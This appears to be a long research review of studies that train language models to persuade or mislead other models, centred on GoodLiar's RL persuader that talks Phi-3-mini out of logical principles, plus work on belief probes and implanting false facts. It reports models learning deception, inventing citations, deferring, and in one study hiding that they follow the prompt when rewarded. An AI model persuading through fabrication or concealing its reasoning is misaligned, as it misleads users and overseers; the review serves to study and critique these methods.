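$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{report})} = \left(\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta}$$

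When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Someone with a β below 1 underweights new evidence, and someone with an α below 1 underweights the base rate.

The difference can change which strategy works best. In the example of Bayesian persuasion, the prosecutor's flawed test raises a Bayesian judge's belief in guilt to 0.5, just enough to convict. The same test would raise the belief of a judge with a β of 0.5 to only 0.40, so she would acquit everyone. To convince her, the prosecutor would need a test that wrongly reports "guilty" for at most 18 percent of innocent defendants. She would then convict 43 defendants in 100, compared with the 60 that the Bayesian judge convicts under the original test. A persuader that had practised only on Bayesian judges would choose the original test and fail to convince her.

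Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models weigh evidence rationally, using records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received the evidence from each case in three parts and decided whether to convict. The researchers report that models convicted more often when the most damaging evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. The order should not matter to a Bayesian who has heard all the evidence. People show a similar bias, so this need not make the models worse stand-ins for human listeners, but it counts against treating them as rational ones.

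Large models could roughly imitate the different formulas when prompted, but small ones could not do so consistently. The small models included Llama 3.1 8B, which Cheng and You had used as the listener when training their persuader. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate imitation reduced Llama's average error from 0.24 to 0.18, on a probability scale from 0 to 1, for formulas with settings outside the range used in training. That is still a large error for a listener whose probabilities are supposed to supply the reward.

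Models trained with listeners that followed several different formulas changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained with Bayesian listeners alone. They also had an advantage when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training.

The researchers also compared simulated decisions with real ones. They fitted Grether's model to the verdicts in 446 court sessions and gave the resulting values of α and β to language models. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 percent more often than when they received only a description of a judge's character. This is some of the best evidence that a simulated listener can be made to decide more like people do. However, the verdicts were based on a fixed body of evidence, and no one in those courtrooms was responding to a language model trained to persuade them.

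Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested PROBE-RPO on people. The 52.5 percent success rate comes from conversations with one language model playing 120 characters. A direct test would have people talk to the model's versions from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and compare how far each version changed their minds.

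## Attacks on beliefs a model holds correctly

Other experiments start with questions the listener answers correctly and count how often an argument makes it switch to a wrong answer. This can't always be measured on contested questions, which may have no right answer.

A language model doesn't have to be trained for persuasion to talk another model out of a correct answer. *The Earth is Flat because* (2024) took factual questions that language models could answer correctly, paired them with generated misinformation, and found that various persuasive strategies easily changed the models' answers in conversation. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 56 percent of the questions in a difficult multiple-choice test correctly. Its accuracy fell to 27 percent after three turns of misleading persuasion, but rose to 94 percent when the messages argued for the correct answer instead.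 Studies of persuaders trained with reinforcement learning therefore have to compare them with persuaders that are only prompted.

### Rewarding a model for refuting logic

Kim and Cho (2025), in *GOODLIAR*, chose targets that should be much harder to shift than exam answers. They trained a persuader to make a model deny five principles:

- If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.
- For any two sets, there is a set that contains both.
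- If A is less than B and B is less than C, then A is less than C.
- The order in which one adds or multiplies two numbers makes no difference.
- Everything is identical to itself.

Before the attack, the model had to show that it held each principle. It had to answer "yes" all 1,000 times it was asked directly whether the principle was true. It also had to correctly answer every question in a multiple-choice set that applied the principle to particular cases, again over many repetitions. One question asks whether Alice and Charlie get the same discount if Alice gets the same as Bob and Bob gets the same as Charlie.

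The 1,000 repetitions add little evidence that the models held a settled view, because Kim and Cho removed almost all randomness from the models' answers. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 51 percent and "no" 49 percent would still almost certainly answer "yes" every time. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence, since each one tests the principle in a different way.

The persuader then writes a single paragraph against the principle. A frozen model receives the paragraph, along with a reminder that the argument may be true or false, and answers whether the principle is true. The persuader's reward is 1 for "no", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "yes".

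The persuader and the listener both start as Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, so the persuader argues against a principle that it would affirm if asked. But its prompt tells it to do this, and training only makes it better at the task, whereas the negotiation agents of 2017 discovered deception while pursuing another goal.

### Learning from recorded arguments

Kim and Cho's learning method extends implicit language Q-learning, an offline method from 2022. A network learns from recorded texts and their rewards to predict how much reward will follow each point in a text. Its predictions lean towards the best recorded outcomes. Suppose four recorded arguments begin the same way, and three earn 0 and one earns 1. The average reward is 0.25, but the method will predict 0.75 if it penalises predictions that are too low nine times as heavily as predictions that are too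 high. The persuader then favours that opening because it has led to a success, and the method does not have to guess the value of texts that nobody has written.

The method can recombine recorded arguments, but it gets no feedback on new ones. After an initial phase, Kim and Cho therefore have the persuader write new arguments, which the frozen model scores before they are added to the data for the next round. They also sometimes show the persuader some of its earlier successful arguments and ask it to write something different. Average rewards were higher with these two additions. Because the persuader gets feedback on its own latest arguments, GoodLiar is only partly offline.

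### Results against repeated prompting

For each principle, Kim and Cho sampled 1,000 arguments from the trained persuader and kept the three that made Phi-3-mini get the most multiple-choice questions wrong. They tested the best argument alone, all three joined together, and a summary of the three.

They compared these with arguments from a repeated prompting method they call LLMaze. An untrained model argues against the principle, explains why it still accepts it, and then attacks its own explanation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo each wrote arguments this way.

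GoodLiar's arguments made listeners deny a principle 84.44 percent of the time on average, and the repeated-prompting arguments did so 67.11 percent of the time. The averages for individual listeners in Kim and Cho's results differ widely.

| Listener | Denied the principle, GoodLiar | Denied the principle, repeated prompting | Extra wrong answers, GoodLiar | Extra wrong answers, repeated prompting |
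|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (training listener) | 100% | 83% | 45% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 85% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 33% | 24% | 18% |

Kim and Cho also name GPT-4o as a listener, but their main results don't include it.

GoodLiar's average of 84.44 percent rests on few cases. With so little randomness, a listener usually denies a principle in every repetition or in none. The average covers 45 combinations of principle, listener and version of the argument, of which 38 succeeded every time and 7 never did. Repeated prompting succeeded every time in 28 of its 45 combinations and some of the time in 5 more. GoodLiar's combinations also aren't independent, because its three versions draw on the same three arguments.

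The two measures can also give different results. GoodLiar's best argument against the first principle made GPT-3.5 Turbo deny it every time, but raised its errors on the related questions by only 5 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, the same argument raised errors by 48 points, although the model still affirmed the principle.

### Choosing the best of 1,000 arguments

Kim and Cho used the same questions to select GoodLiar's arguments and to score them. This inflates the scores, especially for Phi-3-mini, which answered the questions in both steps.

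Suppose 1,000 arguments are equally good, and each has a 30 percent chance of misleading a listener on any one of 20 questions. On average, an argument causes 6 wrong answers. The best of the 1,000 will probably cause 13 or more, but its expected number on 20 new questions is still 6. Kim and Cho could have avoided this problem by choosing arguments on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half. It is also unclear whether the repeated-prompting arguments went through a similar selection.

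GoodLiar's lead was smaller with listeners that weren't used in the selection. Its best single argument raised Phi-3-mini's error rate by an average of 55 percentage points, compared with 28 for the strongest of the three rival writers. The increases were 23 and 15 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 23 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini. The best single argument made GPT-4o-mini deny only two of the five principles, while all three arguments together made it deny four, so some of GoodLiar's success with this listener came from presenting several arguments at once.

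Selection also makes it hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. If Phi-3-mini wrote an effective argument once in 200 attempts before reinforcement learning, 1,000 attempts would produce about five, enough to fill all three places. There is no comparison with the best of 1,000 arguments from the model before training.

The scores of all the sampled arguments, including the bad ones, are better evidence that the training worked. During training, the average reward of 1,000 samples rose, and Phi-3-mini's average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the persuader's typical argument against its training listener. Kim and Cho don't give these averages for the other listeners.

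### Questions with doubtful answers

Some of the questions are poor tests of the principle. Kim and Cho drafted them with ChatGPT, reviewed them by hand, and printed 20 examples for the first principle. One describes a database in which two records are linked if they share a key. Record A is linked to B, and B to C, and the answer marked correct is that A must be linked to C. But A and B could share one key while B and C share another. Another question applies the same rule to synonyms, although a word can share one meaning with a second word and a different meaning with a third.

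An argument that made the listener more careful about when the principle applies could therefore lower its score while improving its answers. Most of the printed questions don't have this fault, so it can't explain an increase of 55 percentage points in errors, but some of the extra "wrong" answers may not be mistakes.

### One message and a small judge

Each attack is a single message, so the listener can't ask the persuader for three numbers that break the rule. That request would expose the argument, because no such numbers exist. There is also no opponent to point this out, as there would be in a debate. Kim and Cho name the lack of longer exchanges as a limitation.

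The persuader can also learn from earlier attempts, while the listener cannot. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), the attacker plans each attempt using a record of past messages and replies, but the target receives each message with no memory of the others. A person who heard a hundred arguments against the same principle would soon become suspicious of the speaker.

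The training reward comes entirely from Phi-3-mini, which also chose and summarised the arguments. Kim and Cho acknowledge that a judge like this may respond to irrelevant features of the prompt. The arguments also worked on two models from another developer, so they don't depend entirely on quirks of Phi-3-mini. But repeated prompting also misled GPT-3.5 Turbo easily, and GPT-4o-mini resisted nearly half of GoodLiar's attacks. All three listeners are old as of October 2026, and the rates could be very different for current models.

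### A murder case with only a defence

Kim and Cho also tried the method on a legal judgement. They gave Phi-3-mini a short summary of the trial of Pamela Smart, whose conviction for conspiring to murder her husband rested on witness testimony and recorded conversations. The model then read a defence lawyer's argument and answered "guilty", "not guilty" or "unsure". The persuader earned a reward for arguments that overturned the guilty verdict. After training, all 20 arguments it wrote led Phi-3-mini to answer "not guilty".

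Kim and Cho present this as a warning about using language models in legal reasoning. But the test was easy for the persuader, because the listener had only a few sentences about the evidence and no prosecutor replied to the defence. A listener in that position could have reasonable doubts without having been deceived. The only judge was the model that had supplied the reward in training. A harder test would add a prosecutor's argument and a judge not used in training, then compare the defence arguments written before and after training.

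### A student extension and a larger effect

In a course report that has not been peer reviewed, three Stanford University students extended GoodLiar to multi-turn conversations, again using Phi-3-mini as both persuader and listener. In most training runs, the persuader became highly successful at making the listener deny the principle, usually with its first message. The effect on multiple-choice accuracy was very small. One version, trained with PPO, lowered accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, less than one question out of the 20 for each principle. Their approximate repeat of GoodLiar's single-message design produced no net change.

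The students tested one argument per principle instead of choosing from 1,000, so selection could explain most of the gap between their results and Kim and Cho's. But they also trained for less time, ran each version only once, and had to write their own questions because Kim and Cho had not released the full set. None of their methods changed any answers about the principle that everything is identical to itself, whereas GoodLiar's best argument against it had raised Phi-3-mini's errors by 71 percentage points. The students' report is too small to refute GoodLiar, but it gives some reason to doubt that a typical argument from such a persuader causes as many errors as the selected ones.

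In August 2026, Acikgoz and colleagues reported a much clearer gain from training. Their persuader's success rate against its training listener rose from about 24 percent to over 93 percent. Against three models it had not trained with, it succeeded 83, 79 and 25 percent of the time. The first two rates suggest that it learned something that works beyond one listener, but the third shows that high success with some new models doesn't guarantee it with others. We would need the untrained persuader's rate against the third model to know whether training helped there at all, since the 24 percent rate was against the training listener.

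The persuader also came to rely more on invented citations. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise found that fabrication increased when models were trained only to shift a listener's beliefs. Invented citations might work on many listeners, because a model that can't look them up can't easily tell them from real ones.

Developers can also make these attacks less successful by strengthening the listener. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports that adding small trained components to a listener's network raised its accuracy by 8.5 to 45.2 percentage points under kinds of persuasive appeal that were not used to train the components.

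### Whether GoodLiar was the first of its kind

In a July 2025 paper in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Kim and Cho call their work "the first to apply RL for training LLMs for manipulating LLMs' internal beliefs". They acknowledge that others had already used reinforcement learning to train attackers, but for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its developer's rules) rather than for changing what a model takes to be true.

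Some earlier work differs too much from GoodLiar to count against the claim. In 2022, Aitchison and colleagues rewarded an agent for misleading others about its role, but the agents in their game didn't use language. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) described a learning agent that tries to convince a verifier of a given answer, whether or not the answer is correct. It aimed to train verifiers that can't be fooled, and it didn't involve a language model attacking another model's existing beliefs.

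The 2024 version of that game, published a year before GoodLiar, is a much closer precedent. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* used reinforcement learning to train a language model, the sneaky prover, to raise another model's belief in something false. But that other model, the verifier, had no prior belief about the solution, so the prover was creating a false belief rather than overturning a correct one.

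In Sarkar and colleagues' Among Us experiments from earlier in 2025, the impostors and crewmates were both language models, and an impostor could gain reward by talking crewmates out of a correct suspicion. That comes closer still in one respect, but the suspicion concerned one player in one game, and the crewmates had not affirmed it 1,000 times beforehand.

Other researchers worked on similar problems at the same time. In June 2025, Ju and colleagues counted persuasion as successful when the listener replaced a true fact with a specified false one. ToMAP, also first circulated in 2025, rewarded its persuader for changing a frozen model's agreement with contested claims. *Battling against Tough Resister*, from the same conference as GoodLiar, used reinforcement learning in a zero-sum game between a persuader and a resister.

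GoodLiar does seem to have done something new. None of these earlier systems used reinforcement learning to train a language model to make another model deny a general principle of logic or mathematics that it had reliably affirmed. The claim that GoodLiar was first is plausible if it refers to that combination of method and target, but not if it refers to training one language model with reinforcement learning to give another false beliefs, which was done earlier with the sneaky prover and the impostors.

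The broader claim doesn't hold even with the word "internal" in it. GoodLiar's reward depends on one answer, which the listener gives with the argument still in its prompt. If changing that answer counts as manipulating an internal belief, so does raising a verifier's score or changing a crewmate's likely vote. If the claim requires evidence that the listener represents the principle differently, Kim and Cho don't provide it, because they examined only the listener's answers. Neither these systems nor the later one by Liu and colleagues rewarded a persuader for changing a representation inside the listener.

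## Whether a model's internal beliefs are changed

Kim and Cho measured only answers. Whether a changed answer is evidence of a changed belief depends on what makes a language model's internal state a belief.

### Four standards for a belief

People usually infer each other's beliefs from choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read every number the network computes, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network, in the form of a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to work out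 what to write.

Researchers search for such marks with a probe. This is a small separate model that receives the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and guesses from them whether the text is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the state marks most sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
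- Coherence: the marks fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and everything else.
- Use: the state guides what the model does.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. In an earlier paper, the same two philosophers examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time when the test included sentences with "not". They had learned to detect some property that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences. Coherence has a similar weakness, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across sentences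 as "this is true".

### Whether predicting text rules out belief

Some researchers think the search for a model's beliefs is misguided. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does "at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors doubt that a system trained only on text can connect words to the things they refer to.

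Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about some things because it helped. Tracking what is true might likewise be useful to a network that learns to predict text. This shows only that predicting text doesn't rule out beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to finding that models have none. They also set aside Bender's worry about reference, since they are interested in whether a state tracks truth and guides action.

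Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues raise a different objection in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state that improves the predictions is not defective, even if it represents the world falsely. Such a state would therefore not be a belief, however accurately it represented the world.

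They think later training can change this. If RLHF rewards truthful answers, the internal states that produce those answers acquire the function of being true and can become beliefs. But they concede that human feedback may reward only what the rater believes is true. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers accepted most of the wrong answers a model gave after RLHF, which shows that the difference between what is true and what raters believe can be large.

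A model that aims at truth also has a reason to be coherent. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the bicycle's gears being sound and 0.6 to their not being sound. Its total squared error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if they are sound and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if they aren't. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the errors would be 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that obeys them and is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. A model that only imitates text has no such reason to be coherent, because the text it learned from contradicts itself.

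To say how strongly a model believes a claim $p$, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether $p$ is the case and compare the probabilities of its possible replies:

$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent}) + P(\text{dissent})}$$

If the model says "yes" or an equivalent with probability 0.6, says "no" with probability 0.2 and otherwise evades the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. PROBE-RPO's questions measured something close to this. Hofweber and colleagues call the result "revealed belief" and warn that the method fails for a model that can lie. It would also fail for a listener that says "yes" to go along with the person asking.

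### Four things a persuasive text might change

A persuasive text could change only a model's answer about a claim, or it could also change the model's answers to other questions that depend on the claim, or the model's internal representation of the claim. Training the model on the text also changes its weights.

| What might change | How to test it | With the text removed and the weights unchanged |
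|---|---|---|
| The stated answer | Ask whether the claim is true, and read the answer or its probability | Back to the original |
| Answers that follow from it | Set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it | Back to the original |
| The internal representation | Read it with a probe, then alter it and see whether the answers change | Back to the original |
| The weights | Ask in a new conversation that doesn't contain the text | The weights have changed, so the effect can last |

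Tests of a model's stated answer differ in how small a change they can detect. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a text shifts all of the model's answer probabilities towards a target. This score would reflect a drop in the probability of "yes" from 90 to 55 percent, whereas a test that recorded only the most likely answer would show no change.

The last column of the table follows from how language models work. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. GoodLiar's arguments never change the listener's weights. If the same question is asked again without the argument, the listener receives its original input and computes its original probabilities. Kim and Cho write that they aim for "persistent belief shifts", but their results can only show that an effect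 spreads across many questions while the argument is in the prompt.

A persuader's message can keep affecting a model after the message is deleted, even if the model's weights haven't changed. If the model replied "you're right, the principle fails" and that reply stays in the conversation, it can still influence what the model writes next. A product that saves notes about past conversations could also carry the concession into a new one. Testing for this would require deleting the persuader's text and the model's replies separately.

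### The split in GoodLiar's results

Kim and Cho based their multiple-choice questions on Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, but they applied the standards to the answers that follow from a principle instead of to the model's internal states. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein take "use" to mean that an internal state guides the model's output, while Kim and Cho take it to mean that the model can apply a principle to staff discounts and train timetables.

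That is still more informative than a single yes-or-no question, and the two measures diverged. The table shows the results for the principle that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. In each pair, the first figure is how often the listener denied the principle, and the second is the increase in its errors on the related questions.

| Text given to the listener | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
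|---|---|---|
| GoodLiar, best argument | 100%, 5.26% | 0%, 48.07% |
| GoodLiar, best three joined | 100%, 10.53% | 100%, 65.38% |
| GoodLiar, summary of the three | 100%, 5.26% | 0%, 24.99% |
| Repeated prompting of GPT-4o | 100%, 7.89% | 0%, 36.53% |
| Repeated prompting of GPT-4o-mini | 100%, 0% | 0%, 4.80% |
| Repeated prompting of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100%, 1.06% | 0%, 30.76% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo denied the principle after all six texts but still applied it almost as well as before. Its mistakes increased by 5.26 percent, or one in nineteen, which could be a single extra mistake. GPT-4o-mini affirmed the principle after five of the six texts but often failed to apply it.

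If the same internal state produced both a model's answer about the principle and its answers to questions that depend on it, a text that changed that state should change both. Judging by the direct question, the best argument eliminated GPT-3.5 Turbo's belief in the principle, but judging by the related questions, the belief was nearly intact. The results were reversed for GPT-4o-mini. Whichever measure is called "the belief", the other shows that this belief has little to do with the rest of what the model says.

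On the other four principles, GoodLiar's best arguments did raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors, by 21 to 35 percent. But texts produced by repeatedly prompting GPT-4o-mini made GPT-3.5 Turbo deny four of the five principles every time without adding any errors. A denial by GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore poor evidence that anything else has changed.

GPT-4o-mini may have made these errors without giving up the principle. GoodLiar's best argument confuses equality with belonging to the same group. A model that picked up this looser sense of "equal" could still affirm the principle in mathematics but hesitate to apply it to time zones or discounts. Some of the questions, such as those about database records and synonyms, have doubtful answers anyway.

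### Deference and role-play

GPT-3.5 Turbo's denials look like deference, meaning that the model gives the answer the prompt seems to call for. In their training question, Kim and Cho tell the model that a person A argues against the principle, present the argument, and ask what the model believes "after listening" to it. A model trained on human conversations could easily take this as a cue to say that it has changed its mind.

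In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued against models' correct answers to yes-or-no questions. After each message, they asked the question again separately and read the answer from the probabilities of the first token. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.2 3B switched from the right answer to the wrong one 95.7 percent of the time within four messages. Across the experiments, 82.5 percent of its changes came immediately after the first message. If this model had a belief to begin with, almost any objection was enough to remove it. GPT-4o-mini switched on only 16 percent of the same general-knowledge questions.

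Their experiment also contains some evidence of role-play. When a prompt assigned GPT-4o-mini a level of self-esteem, such as low self-esteem, the model switched its answer on 35.5 percent of the general-knowledge questions instead of 16 percent. The prompt contained no information about the questions, so the extra changes can't be a response to evidence. The model was probably playing someone who gives in easily. For Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the same kind of prompt slightly reduced the rate, from 42.1 to 38 percent.

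A simple and useful control for GoodLiar's results would be to tell the listener, GPT-3.5 Turbo, that person A denies the principle, without giving any argument, and count how often it answers "no". If it did so nearly every time, the content of the arguments would hardly matter.

### Reading and altering representations

A model's answers alone don't show whether it believes what it says or is only deferring, so some researchers look inside the network. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories in which a character either sees or misses an event. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, while an all-knowing observer would believe it contains almond milk.

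Linear probes could read the observer's view from many parts of the network. They could read Noor's view from only a small group of parts in the middle layers, with over 80 percent accuracy. Some of these parts represented both views.

To find out whether the model used these representations, Zhu and colleagues altered them while it answered questions about what characters believed. In stories where the character had missed the event, the unaltered model was right 33 percent of the time. This rose to 66 percent when they pushed the activations in the direction associated with a statement being true for the character and false for the observer. Pushing them in a random direction had no effect. The targeted push also lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent in stories where the character had seen the event.

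This is good evidence that the representations meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, but it doesn't settle which belief is the model's own. Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's. It could equally be the model's representation of what is true in the story, and nobody thinks the model believes that Noor, the barista in the story, exists. The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that a model has been persuaded. A network that can represent a character's false belief alongside the facts can presumably also represent person A's opinion of a principle, and may answer from that opinion without adopting it.

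The same ambiguity affects probes that track persuasion through a conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses them to estimate, turn by turn, whether the person being persuaded has changed their mind, what their personality is like and which rhetorical strategies the persuader uses. These probes measure the model's understanding of someone in a transcript, so they could work perfectly even if the model agreed with neither speaker.

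*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) comes closer to testing the model's internal beliefs. The researchers found a direction in the activations of Gemma, a Google model, that separated factual answers from false ones. They then gave the model prewritten conversations, including one in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The representation flipped for questions about the conversation's topic, marking false answers as factual, but stayed about the same for unrelated questions.

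So even with the weights fixed, text can change an internal representation that researchers had taken to track facts. If that representation is a belief, the conversation changed it. But these were role-plays that Gemma had not written. The representation may track what is true according to the current conversation, in which case it flipped because the model had identified which role it was continuing.

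### False facts in the prompt and in the weights

Other researchers have deliberately tried to make models believe false facts, mainly to test how models behave under conditions that don't exist. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this and defines the depth of a belief by how widely the model applies it, how well it survives challenges, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of real knowledge.

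One method of implanting a false belief changes only the prompt. For each of 24 false facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. Another method, synthetic document finetuning, changes the weights. A language model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, and researchers then train the target model on them. The target model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the false facts ranged from a golfer's career decision to gravity following an inverse cube law.

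One false fact was that people bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test how widely the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training on documents both worked well on tasks like these. A model can therefore use a false claim in a series of indirect tasks just because the claim is in its prompt, so GPT-4o-mini's many errors after reading GoodLiar's argument don't show a deep change in its beliefs.

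The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to say what they actually believed, or by having Claude argue against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, and Slocum and colleagues report that these models' internal representations of it had stayed distinct from those of genuine knowledge. Models trained on documents usually kept defending the false fact, and their representations of it usually resembled those of genuine knowledge.

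Even this training had trouble instilling claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. This resembles the split in GoodLiar's results, although here the false claim had been trained into the weights. GoodLiar's targets, such as the principle that everything is identical to itself, are at least as basic as the law of gravity. If 40,000 documents about one false law left the model with a fragile belief, it would be surprising if a single paragraph did better. However, Slocum and colleagues did not test persuasive arguments against logical principles.

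Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide the most relevant internal evidence. They put false facts in a labelled part of the prompt and measured how often Qwen3-8B acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, the ordinary model did so only 9 percent of the time. When it acted on a false fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt.

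They then translated activations from the middle of the network into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. These words came up much more when the ordinary model had a false fact in its prompt than when the prompt was empty. The model could repeat the fact and still represent it as false, as one would expect from deference. However, they took most of these readings while feeding the ordinary model text written by another model, because the ordinary model rarely acted on the facts itself. A bare statement may also have less effect inside the network than a well-made argument.

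To overcome the ordinary model's resistance, Sutradhar and Roger trained a version of it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it in the labelled part of the prompt. With 10,000 facts in the training data, the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the prompt 86 percent of the time. Words for falsehood came up about as rarely as they did for true facts. This suggests that a fact in the prompt can work much like real knowledge, but only after training changes how the model treats such facts. When challenged, the model still gave up these facts more easily than models trained on each fact separately.

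Sutradhar and Roger also trained this model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 when it acted on the fact without citing the prompt and 0 otherwise. The model then cited the prompt less often in other tests too. But a model can earn this reward by hiding that it is following the prompt, and they warn that training on their measure makes it less trustworthy as evidence of belief. The same problem would arise if someone trained a persuader on a reading of the listener's internal state.

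The results for Qwen and Gemma seem to conflict, since a false fact in the prompt left one model's internal representation of falsehood in place while a role-play reversed the other's. But the experiments used different models and different methods of reading their representations, and a long conversation gives a model much more context to follow than one sentence does. GoodLiar's paragraph-long arguments are between the two in length, and neither experiment shows how they would affect a listener's representations.

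### Whether the model acts on what it represents

A belief should also guide action, and persuaded models don't always act on the beliefs they state. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that persuasion with relevant facts shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs by 72.7 percent, and appeals to empathy shifted them by 65.7 percent. Changes in the commercial models' behaviour hardly depended on the persuasion technique. If changes in stated belief reliably changed behaviour, the techniques that shifted stated beliefs most should also have changed behaviour most.

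*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) describes a cleaner way to test this. The researchers ask for the model's opinion in a separate step that plays no part in its later work, then give it a task such as writing code until all tests pass. They record how the model does the task, so they could detect an effect of a persuaded opinion even if the finished code were the same.

A model can also fail to act on information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to fetch a key to open a door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way anyway.

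They used probes to read where the model took itself to be and whether it had the key, and they inferred from its choices how much it valued each outcome. The belief-action gap is the value it loses by not taking the best action for its own beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

Here $a$ is the action the model took, $a'$ is any action it could have taken, and the averages use the probabilities that the probes read. Suppose probes of a buyer model read a 0.2 probability that a bicycle's gears are sound. The bicycle costs 5, and it is worth 10 if the gears are sound and 0 if they aren't. Buying is worth 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3 on average and walking away is worth 0, so a model that buys has a gap of 3.

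In the maze, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model wrote out its reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. A clearer internal representation of its position doesn't explain the drop, because probes identified the model's exact location 35 percent of the time before the reasoning and only 13 percent afterwards. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, the model's action tended to follow the new text. Editing the internal representations directly gave them much less control.

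If this carries over to persuasion, a text could change what a model does without changing the beliefs a probe can read, and a probe could detect a new belief that the model never acts on. A maze is very different from an argument about logic, but the maze result shows why researchers need to test whether a model uses the beliefs a probe detects.

Microsoft has released the weights of Phi-3-mini, GoodLiar's training listener, so researchers could run such a test on it. They would look for a representation that marks mathematical statements as true or false, and check that altering it changes the model's answers. They would then show the model either one of GoodLiar's arguments or a paragraph that only reports that person A denies the principle. If the argument reversed the marks for both the principle and its consequences, and the report didn't reverse the mark for the principle, the argument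 would have changed something like a belief for as long as it stayed in the prompt. If the answer changed but the marks did not, the model would probably have been going along with the argument. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini, so outsiders can't run the same test on the two listeners whose answers split.

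## How persuasion training raises fabrication, and what reduces it

A persuader rewarded for changing a listener's answers may learn to invent facts. Fabrications are hard to count on open topics, because a claim may be true even if nobody gave it to the persuader. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Boyi Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University avoid this problem by giving the persuader a fixed list of evidence and counting any factual claim that nothing on the list supports as a fabrication.

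### Prosecutors with a fixed list of evidence

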